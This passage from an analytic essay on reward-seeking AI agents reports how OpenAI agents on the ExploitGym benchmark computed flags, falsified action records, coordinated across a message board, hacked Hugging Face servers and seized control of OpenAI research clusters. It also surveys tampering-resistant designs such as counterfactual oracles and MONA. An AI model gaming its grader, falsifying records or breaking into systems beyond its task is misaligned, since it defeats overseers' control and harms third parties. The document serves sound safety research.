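The two Anthropic studies therefore differ on how far the damage spreads. Part of the reason may be how the model in each study interpreted cheating. A model that treats exploiting a test as a betrayal of its developers may come to act against them in other situations, while a model that treats it as part of getting through training has no reason to. Some developers rely on this difference and tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Højmark and colleagues describe this technique, called inoculation prompting, as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable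 behaviour.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* finds the newer result slightly reassuring, because it suggests that the harm from automatic scoring may stay within tasks that look like scored ones. The blogger Nostalgebraist explains this by proposing that reflexes, such as the clickbait openings, carry over from training to ordinary use, but elaborate plans to get a score don't, because they have no purpose when nothing is being scored. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, adds that models may distinguish automatic graders, which they can hack, from graders that make looser judgements, which they can only flatter. Models may place human users in the second group.

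Much ordinary work looks like a scored task. Most professional software comes with automatic tests, and an assistant asked to make them pass is in nearly the same position as a model in training. Hacker-Opus also repeatedly tried to get around the safety monitoring meant for deployed models so that it could cheat on a task. Qi and colleagues say that normal behavioural tests would hardly reveal anything wrong with it, because it behaves well without a grader.

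### Why varied training may favour seeking the score

Companies train their models on many kinds of task, and this variety may encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait is any property of a model's behaviour whose frequency researchers can measure, such as reasoning about the grader. The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for one such trait, reasoning about how to get reward, and proposes that more varied training makes this trait more likely.

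The reason is that a local habit gets reinforced only on its own kind of task, while a general strategy gets reinforced everywhere. Suppose a training run has 1,000 batches, divided equally among N kinds of task. Each kind has a local habit that gains 0.01 in log odds from every batch of that kind, or 10/N in total. A general strategy, "work out what the checker tests for and satisfy it", gains only half as much per batch but gains it from all 1,000, for a total of 5. The general strategy starts out rare, at log odds of −4 against the local habit, which is a share of about 2%. After training, its log odds on each kind of task are

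−4 + 5 − 10/N = 1 − 10/N.

| Kinds of task | Final log odds of the general strategy | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0.01% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 71% |

These numbers are invented, and real habits don't gain a fixed amount from each batch. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. One reader's summary is that reward-seeking must transfer between environments better than the model can learn the skills specific to each one.

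Another reader makes a good objection, that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of "work out what the user wants and do it", which is just as general as "work out what the checker tests for and satisfy it". Variety in training favours both over local habits, but doesn't favour either one over the other.

Tasks on which the checker and the user disagree favour the strategy of satisfying the checker. Suppose both strategies pass 60% of the sound tasks, but on exploitable tasks this strategy passes 90% and the other still passes 60%. If one task in 20 is exploitable, the strategy of satisfying the checker passes 61.5% of all tasks and the other passes 60%. The difference is small, but it always favours the same strategy, and many small differences can add up over a long training run.

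If developers repaired every exploitable task, reward-seeking would lose its advantage. Training would not select against it either, because a model that correctly predicts a sound grader submits the same answers as one that does what the user wants. Qi and colleagues doubt that companies can repair every task, since exploitation is very hard to eliminate from very large training runs and will probably become harder to eliminate as models improve.

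### The score, the grader's approval or a finished task

"Reward-seeking" covers several motives that usually lead to the same behaviour. A model might want to complete the task as its instructions define it, to have the grader approve its work, or to have a high number recorded. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* explains why training may fail to separate them. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file, which records the reward but doesn't affect training. If the model edits the file, training doesn't reinforce that behaviour. But if it can't reach the file, its best option is to pass the tests, and training reinforces the motive along with the behaviour. Which motives survive therefore depends partly on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different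 risks.

The motives would lead to different behaviour in unusual situations.

| What the model wants | The grader accepts anything | Somebody leaves the recorded score open to editing | Nobody grades the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| To complete the task | Does the work | Leaves the score alone | Does the work |
| The grader's approval | Submits whatever is easiest | Leaves the score alone | Has no reason to do the work |
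| A high recorded score | Submits whatever is easiest | Edits the score | Has no reason to do the work |

Højmark and colleagues' coding experiments are evidence that the first motive is not a full explanation. Loops and comprehensions complete the task equally well, so a model whose only goal was to complete it would have had no reason to switch. The promise experiment is less clear, because in one set of documents the grader rewarded exactly what would serve that goal. None of these experiments separates seeking approval from seeking the score, because the invented graders showed approval by giving higher scores.

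Hacker-Opus's willingness to alter its reward function suggests that it wanted the score. But in its chain of thought it mentioned satisfying the grader as well as scoring highly, and Qi and colleagues also describe its harmful actions as pursuing success at the task. Stealing an answer key would help a model that wanted either a high score or a satisfied grader. It would also help one that wanted to succeed at the task, if the model thought of the task as producing the answers in the key.

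It is also unclear whether these models want reward for its own sake. A model could instead satisfy graders to keep training from changing some other goal, as in deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately includes both possibilities, because both kinds of model follow the grader as long as it has power over them. Once graders could no longer affect its goal, a model protecting another goal would stop trying to satisfy them, while a model that wants approval for its own sake would keep looking for a grader to please.

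## What have agents done to the systems that score them?

In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to satisfy a grader they had misunderstood. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to break in through that flaw. The agent then submits a secret string that the software guards, called a flag, as evidence that it got in.

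Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the usual filters against dangerous hacking.

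The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw the agent has to use gives no way to reach the flag. One agent worked out that its target program discarded the output of the flawed step, so nothing it did there could reveal the flag. It had noticed that other agents were installing software from the same server, and it left a request for help where they might see it.

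Other agents found the message and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Why they continued after finding the answers

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that anyone could calculate the flags from published information about the benchmark. Another obtained a real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. According to METR, the agents took under four hours to develop a cheat for the whole benchmark.

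OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so submitting a calculated flag would have earned full marks. The agents didn't know this. Their instructions said they would fail if they used any flaw other than the intended one. The paper that introduced ExploitGym also describes a scorer that checks how an agent got its flag. The agents concluded that something would read the record of their actions, and that even seeing a calculated flag might disqualify them.

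Hundreds of agents worked on making a calculated flag look as if it had been won honestly. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of this work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Some agents tried to make the benchmark load an easier version of their target. Others ran experiments to find out what happened during scoring, and some falsified small parts of their own action records.

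The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

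METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
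| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's account fits the order of events better, since an agent that can already calculate every flag has little use for a list of them. But the two motives overlap, because a record of someone solving the task in the intended way, if such a solution existed, would also have satisfied the check the agents imagined. In a separate post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also accepts that beliefs about the grader kept many agents attacking days after they had found the right flag.

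### An incentive based on a false belief

One can draw two causal diagrams of this evaluation. The first shows how OpenAI's scorer worked, and the second shows how the agents thought it worked:

Flag → score;

Flag → score ← record of how the agent got the flag.

In the first diagram, the record has no path to the score, so an agent gains nothing by controlling the record. In the second, the record has a path to the score, as does anything that affects the record or the program that reads it. The agents acted as if the second diagram were correct. To predict what an agent will try to influence, engineers therefore need to know both how its evaluator works and what the agent believes about it.

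Suppose an agent has a calculated flag and can submit only once. It believes with probability p that the scorer checks its method, in which case the flag will fail. If it submits at once, it expects to pass with probability 1 − p. If it first looks for a way past the check, and finds one with probability s, its chance of passing becomes

(1 − p) + ps.

The search therefore adds ps to the agent's chance. With p = 0.9 and s = 0.05, the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.145, which is a good reason to keep searching if the agent has days of budget left and no other use for them. In reality the scorer made no such check, so the search could not have helped, however well it went.

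The agents may even have failed because of this. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs and that they probably never submitted anything. They would have passed if they had submitted their calculated flags on the first night.

These agents had an incentive similar to that of the agent with a reason to cover the camera's lens, although there was no camera in this case. They also tried to find out what their reward depended on, as Cohen's agent does with its piece of paper, but they did so by breaking into another company.

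Some of the agents' decisions seem to have depended on whether an action would help them. The coordinating agent had other agents check whether Hugging Face's computers were connected to the ones that ran the benchmark's targets. When they found no connection, it seemed to stop prioritising the attack. Another agent planned to interfere with the scoring directly, but dropped the plan after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might make the agent fail in more than 20%.

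Other decisions are harder to explain by a desire for a high score. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would help the others learn about the scorer. One agent agreed to end its run early for this purpose, even though it had a very large budget left. It believed it had disqualified itself by seeing a calculated flag, and reasoned that "our own utility maybe already near zero". Even so, it had nothing to gain by ending early.

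OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it thinks the habit of collaborating spread from there. If so, these agents behaved as if they had a stake in one another's scores, although each run had its own score. Someone analysing each agent's incentives separately would have missed this.

METR found that the agents often planned to get past automatic security checks, but it found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to escape human notice. All the reasoning it saw about altering records was aimed at the automatic scorer. The agents may have focused on automatic systems because they thought a program would decide their score, or the AI that searched the transcripts may have missed subtler cases, which METR doesn't rule out.

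### Was the benchmark to blame?

The agents knew the difference between their targets and other people's computers. METR found many that described the attack as outside the scope of their task, and none that decided it was an intended part of it. This is evidence against seeing the attack as too much enthusiasm for the assigned work, which in ExploitGym is breaking into software. The benchmark surely made the attack easier, though, because it put agents in the frame of mind to look for security flaws and selected tasks where that skill is useful.

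Similar behaviour had appeared on tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on files on the internet, which the agent couldn't reach, so it tried to exploit the software server to get online. Another agent had to post a message with a certain time stamp on a simulated social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time stamp, and training rewarded it for this. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that such probing had become more common as the run went on.

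The impossible tasks have a better claim to be the cause. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. (The developers' estimate of 30–40% impossible tasks is higher than 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer also accepted flags that agents had obtained in unintended ways.)

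An agent gains more from altering the evaluator when the task is harder, and most when the task is impossible. If honest work can never pass, altering the evaluator is worth trying at any chance of success, and a penalty that only takes away the agent's pass does not deter it, since the agent would have failed anyway. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason. This fits the same explanation, since an agent that has exhausted the honest methods and still has reasoning budget left can only use it on dishonest ones.

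Repairing the tasks would therefore have removed much of the incentive. It wouldn't help with real work, where people often ask for impossible things without knowing it.

The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part. One recognised that the attack went beyond what it was supposed to do but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as permission, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

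A few agents refused to take part. METR describes one that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that declined after reading the board. Agents that did join the attack sometimes objected to particular methods. When one proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The email might well have helped them, so the incentive didn't determine everything the agents did.

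In the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR searched, no agent told a human what it had seen. METR found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report but didn't look for one.

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises computers outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100, even though the incentive presumably remained because the task was still to capture a flag. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they don't show whether a model with more to gain, or one that knew it was being watched, would respond in the same way.

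OpenAI and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about the main lesson. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and misleading messages from other agents, and proposes both stronger security and better training. Mowshowitz, in *AI #178*, objects that isolation was never the problem. In his view the models want to complete tasks even by methods they know the user would forbid, and more secure isolation doesn't address that cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, adds that the company's report contains almost none of the agents' own reasoning.

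The dispute is partly about which condition to call the cause. The attack needed a way out of the isolated environment, a task that honest work couldn't complete, and a model willing to break into other people's computers. Removing any one of these would probably have prevented it. But preventing the first two depends on engineers never making a mistake, while the model's willingness is present in every task it does, so Mowshowitz seems right to worry about that most.

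METR's findings are less certain because it had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR found that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI also removed some details before publication, although METR says none of the undisclosed removals affected its conclusions.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the investigators to the events of 7 to 13 July. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, complains that this left out both how the behaviour arose and the other occasions on which agents compromised OpenAI's systems. There is therefore much better evidence about what these agents wanted during that week than about how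 they came to want it.

### The agents that reached OpenAI's own computers

The agents had also been working on OpenAI's systems. From 9 July, one of them tried to replace software the evaluation relied on with a version it controlled. If its target had loaded this version, the agent could have completed its task. The replacement reached the server that stored such software, but OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it.

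Two more incidents occurred on 19 July, after the period METR examined. In one evaluation, agents escaped their isolated environment and took control of the physical or virtual machine hosting it, from which they could reach connected systems. In another, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left on the software server. They used the keys to regain administrator access, then used that access to become administrators of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

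This cluster supported the simulated computers in which OpenAI's agents work, so the agents had gained control over part of the hardware and software on which agents like them ran. OpenAI has since said, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents built on others' work that day to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. If the agents wanted to learn how OpenAI scored them, this was a more direct route than Hugging Face.

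The second group benefited from what earlier agents had left behind and understood what they had found, unlike a sorting procedure that benefits from a clock slowed by an earlier one. OpenAI had wiped the server on 6 July, which erased the first message board, and agents had set up a new one within about two days.

These agents' aims are less clear. OpenAI's technical report describes their steps in much more detail than their reasons, and no outside investigator has published a study of that day like METR's. Retrieving the grading code fits the motive that METR found among the earlier agents. The agents might have created administrator accounts and exposed internal systems to the internet for the same reason, or they might have kept gaining access because it had been useful before.

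The second model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's then forthcoming Astra model but had different later training. GPT-5.6 Sol also played a part in July. This is evidence against the idea that one unusually persistent model explains everything, but all three models came from the same company and were probably trained on many of the same tasks.

### How often does this happen?

The rates in the July incident vary widely depending on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the main message board were at most about 6% of them. Of those 1,200, about 58% attacked Hugging Face. Among the agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% did. The 6% figure is a share of all the agents, including many with solvable tasks or small budgets, while the 90% figure covers only agents that had already found other agents.

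The figures depend just as much on what counts as cheating, so it would be a mistake to compare them as if they measured one tendency to cheat. NVIDIA's figure of 14.5% for its kernel-writing agents includes exploits that might have started as programming mistakes. A count of calculated flags would include agents that never touched another company's server, while OpenAI's test of compromised computers would leave those agents out.

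The two cases also differ as evidence of planning. A kernel can stop the timer early without anyone intending it, whereas breaking into Hugging Face had to be deliberate, and the agents wrote down what they hoped to find there. The behaviour with the lower rate is therefore not necessarily less worrying.

### Minsky's machine and the proofs of 2026

Unlike the ExploitGym agents, Minsky's machine doesn't cheat. It turns the Earth into supercomputers to find a real proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so even a perfect proof checker would not remove its incentive to acquire hardware.

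The story depends on a machine that can plan about factories and power stations and act on those plans. It also depends on the machine's existing computers not being enough. If they would find a proof with probability v, all the computers in the world can add at most 1 − v to its chance of success. When v is 0.99, the gain is at most 0.01. A machine whose only goal was to find a proof would still take the extra computers if doing so had no drawbacks, but even a small drawback or risk of failure would be enough to deter it.

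Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that the Riemann hypothesis was proved via Claude in November 2026, with the proof written in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems and write proofs in enough detail for a small core program to check every step. Producing the proof took far less computing power than Minsky's hypothetical machine would have gained by taking over the Earth's resources.

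In May OpenAI published the most famous of a long series of results that year, a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), the disproof emerged while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would recommend the disproof to a leading journal without hesitation. An unreleased OpenAI model also solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade and wrote each solution as a Lean proof. According to the newsletter *AI scammers built more trust than humans*, all ten cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's customer prices.

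Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture the same summer (*AI #178*), and that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems in October (*AI #190*). Evaluating an unreleased model on an automatically checked task can thus lead to a celebrated theorem or to break-ins serious enough for a criminal investigation.

Part of the answer is what gets checked. A flag is supposed to show that an agent broke into something, but an agent that can calculate the flag doesn't need to break in. This is why ExploitGym's designers wanted to check the method as well, and why the agents thought they had something to hide. A valid proof is itself the achievement, whether the prover found it by insight, by brute force or by copying an idea from another agent, so the prover has no need to disguise its method.

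The Jacobian conjecture is that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant (a quantity calculated from the map) is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial map reverses the map. A mathematician can confirm a counterexample without knowing anything about the computer that found it, by checking that the determinant is a non-zero constant and that the map sends two different inputs to the same output.

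Proof checkers still have weak points. The formal statement may not mean what people think it means, so a correct proof may establish the wrong theorem. A proof may rest on an extra assumption that its readers overlook. The core program may contain a bug, and an agent with access to the computer could in principle alter the checker or its report. Isolating the machine doesn't address the first two problems, because they lie in the criterion or in how people read the result. Bugs and tampering are problems with the evaluator.

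Anyone who has the proof can check it again on a different computer or with a different checker, which would expose an agent that had altered the checker on its own server. This protects mathematicians who wait for a second check before they believe a result. It gives less protection during training, where the reward usually arrives as soon as the first checker reports success, so an agent that corrupted that checker would be rewarded long before anyone examined the proof.

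Checking a proof also does not reveal how a theorem prover found it. The prover could take over extra computers, use them to find a valid proof and return it with no trace of where the computing power came from. The ExploitGym agents' flags were correct too, so their scores alone would not have revealed the attack. To find out whether a prover had tried to gain resources, investigators would have to look at the commands it ran and the systems it contacted, as METR did.

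Published successes are also a biased sample, because they come from problems that the system solved. On ExploitGym, the trouble came overwhelmingly from tasks that no model had solved. For mathematics, the comparable evidence would be failed runs, especially those in which an agent with plenty of budget left had concluded that the statement was false or too hard for it to prove. If its score depends on passing and it can access its checker, such an agent has the same reason to look for another way to pass as one facing an impossible hacking task.

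Even if investigators examined a set of runs and found them all clean, they could conclude little about rare behaviour unless the set was large. If one run in twenty involved an attempt to interfere with the checker or gain more hardware, ten independent runs would all be clean about 60% of the time. Investigators would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and those runs would have to resemble the ones that people are worried about.

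The 2026 proofs show that extraordinary skill at satisfying a formal criterion doesn't require a planet's worth of hardware. They count against the idea that such an optimiser must seize large resources before it can succeed at something this hard. They provide little evidence about what the same models would do with an impossible problem and a checker they could access. Finding that out costs far more than checking a theorem. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of model time on some 1,300 transcripts and still had to take much of the analysis on trust.

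## Which designs remove the incentive, and at what cost?

Reading an agent's transcripts afterwards is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for designs under which the agent would gain nothing by interfering. Each design blocks a path by which the agent's actions could affect its score through some part of the world.

Most everyday safeguards, such as passwords, isolated machines and monitors, are barriers that make interference harder but leave its reward in place. For example, the sorting agent's attempt to edit its checker had an 80% chance of success. If engineers cut that chance to 10%, the agent does better by sorting honestly when a list sorted that way has a 60% chance of passing, but it still does better by editing the checker when that chance is only 5%. A perfect barrier would remove the incentive, but real barriers usually leave some chance that interference will succeed.

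A useful system needs some way to influence the world. An oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, can still influence the people who read its answers, even if engineers lock its computer in a vault. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats a 2012 point by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle offers little safety if its goals conflict with those of its users.

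*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to narrow this channel. Its "low-bandwidth" oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. In the paper's model, the oracle would still choose a message that got it released if the list contained one. Combining such oracles can undo the protection. If people consider every 5-bit message safe and ask each of two oracles for half of a 10-bit answer, the halves can form any of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked.

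### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) uses a locked room to change the agent's incentive. The room contains an operator and the computer that runs the agent. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode.

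The agent's rewards for an episode are fixed before anything it wrote can affect the outside world, so persuading the operator to seize a data centre would not increase the total reward it maximises. An ordinary isolated agent, by contrast, would benefit from escaping.

But the boxed agent has to learn this from experience, and it faces the same ambiguity as the agent with the box and the camera. It might suppose that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the box that later changes the cell.

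Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising memory. Each of the agent's models of the world may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one. The model's starting weight includes a factor of β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 1,024. A model in which the outside world stands still during an episode should need fewer cells than one that tracks changes in it, so the agent should come to favour the first kind. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only such harmless models approaches 1.

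The proof assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, and that nobody has tampered with the agent's computer. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than a true one. The last assumption is the most doubtful. The evidence for it is that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning.

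The theorem also covers only the agent's eventual behaviour. For the time before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody could run the agent as defined, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

Inside the room, the agent still has an incentive to influence the operator. It is rewarded for a convincing answer, and correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that after a faulty answer, a team of operators could ask for a new proposal and, in the next episode, for the best argument against it, and so become better judges each time. They also consider whether the agent could blackmail the operator by threatening a disaster outside unless it gets the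 maximum reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

That reply works for a threat the operator recognises. It is less reassuring about a persuasive but faulty design for, say, a chemical plant, because the operator would follow the design in good faith and could cause an explosion as a side effect.

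The rule about the door also gives the agent an incentive to keep the operator in the room until the time limit. If the agent expects 0.5 points per step and 20 steps remain, it loses 10 points if the operator leaves.

Cohen and colleagues allow an automatic grader to replace the operator on simple tasks. A proof checker would not reward eloquence, which removes much of the agent's incentive to persuade. But the checker would then be inside the room, and the design does not stop the agent from gaining by interfering with things there, including the checker.

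### An oracle scored when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers. Before anyone sees an answer, a random device determines whether it will be hidden. Usually it isn't, and the oracle gets a score of 0 and shuts down before people read the answer. Occasionally the device triggers an "erasure", which means nobody ever reads the answer and an automatic system later scores its accuracy against what happened.

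Let F be the quantity that people ask about, o the oracle's answer, and E the event of an erasure. The reward is

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. An example is −(F − o)². Only erasures affect the reward, and in an erasure nobody reads o, so o can't change F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the prediction. A message that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would earn nothing, because the oracle earns nothing whenever it has readers.

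Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if no prediction were published.

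An oracle scored on its published answers would instead have to predict 10.5 for that company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Its forecast would be perfectly accurate and would have raised the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy, but people often don't want it. For example, someone who asks about future dangers hopes that the warning will prevent them.

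The design has other drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. People can ask only questions that an automatic system can settle without them, so asking whether a drug works is useless unless somebody tests the drug during an erasure. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle plans with, so real users never lose an answer.

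Most of these drawbacks disappear for a formal criterion. A proof is valid whether or not anyone reads it, and a checker can score it without people. But Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the automatic scorer can't be manipulated. A prover that found a bug in its checker would be rewarded in every erasure for exploiting it.

### Judging plans by the present score

Designers can also make an agent indifferent to changes in its scoring program. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse an idea they credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, which is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. When an ordinary agent plans at time k, it adds up R(S_t; Θ_t), the reward that the program in force at each later time t gives to the state of the world S_t. The redesigned agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_k), the reward that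 its current program, Θ_k, gives to each of those states.

If the sorting agent spends its hour making the checker accept anything and then returns a blank page, the altered checker passes the page but the original would fail it, so under this design the plan is worth 0 instead of 0.8.

This removes one reason to alter the reward function but can create another. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a user. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's program mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who then corrects the program. The agent can also change the program directly by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current program, and foresees that a corrected program would make it stop gathering rocks, avoids the user and keeps gathering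 them. Omohundro makes the same argument about a chess robot that resists learning checkers.

A second version plans as though it will always follow its present program, even though it will follow whatever program it has later. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek the tiles, so the user corrects it along the way and it gathers diamonds. The drawback is that it also doesn't protect its program from accidents or vandals. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some common training algorithms may naturally produce one version or the other.

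Their result for the second version assumes that the program affects only the agent's choices, and that it rewards states of the world, not its own contents. The first assumption fails if, for example, other people can inspect the program before deciding whether to cooperate with the agent.

Neither version is protected against false inputs. In another grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

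The method also depends on the agent actually planning in this way, which reinforcement learning on the recorded score doesn't ensure.

### Leaving a route out of the score

Path-specific objectives extend this idea to any part of the world that designers don't want an agent to use as a means. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. The designers choose a default action and work out how the delicate part would develop under it. They then score every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way. This leaves no path from the action through the delicate part to the score, so by the graphical criterion the agent has no incentive to control that part.

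The table shows how this affects the sorting agent, which has an hour and can use 20 minutes of it to request a second processor. If the score assumes the agent has one processor whatever it does, the request only wastes time, leaving 40 minutes for a search that needs 100.

| What the score holds fixed | Search with one processor | Ask for a second | Edit the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
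| The checker | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The number of processors | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each change removes only the incentive it was meant to remove. Holding both fixed makes honest search the best plan, but the agent then succeeds 60% of the time, whereas it would have succeeded 80% of the time by honestly requesting a processor.

The agent can still take advantage of changes it didn't seek. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream, and the agent can push them into a river. The short way is worth 10 points and the long way 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10 points. An agent scored as if the person stayed on the path goes the long way, but if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way.

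Leaving a route out of the score doesn't stop effects from travelling along it, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues say that people can hardly prove a system stable, although an example can show that it is unstable. Designers must also know the causal diagram and estimate what would have happened under the default action. Beyond a single step, no experiment can establish what would have happened without further assumptions, although a simulation can.

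### Rewarding one step at a time

Sebastian Farquhar later led work at Google DeepMind on *MONA*, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The method trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which removes its incentive to act now for the sake of later reward. A purely short-sighted agent would be useless for long tasks, so each step's reward includes an overseer's judgement of how much that step will help later, made without seeing how things turn out.

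A MONA agent provably has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all of these. The MONA agent can therefore gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by preparing a deception that would increase its reward later.

In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

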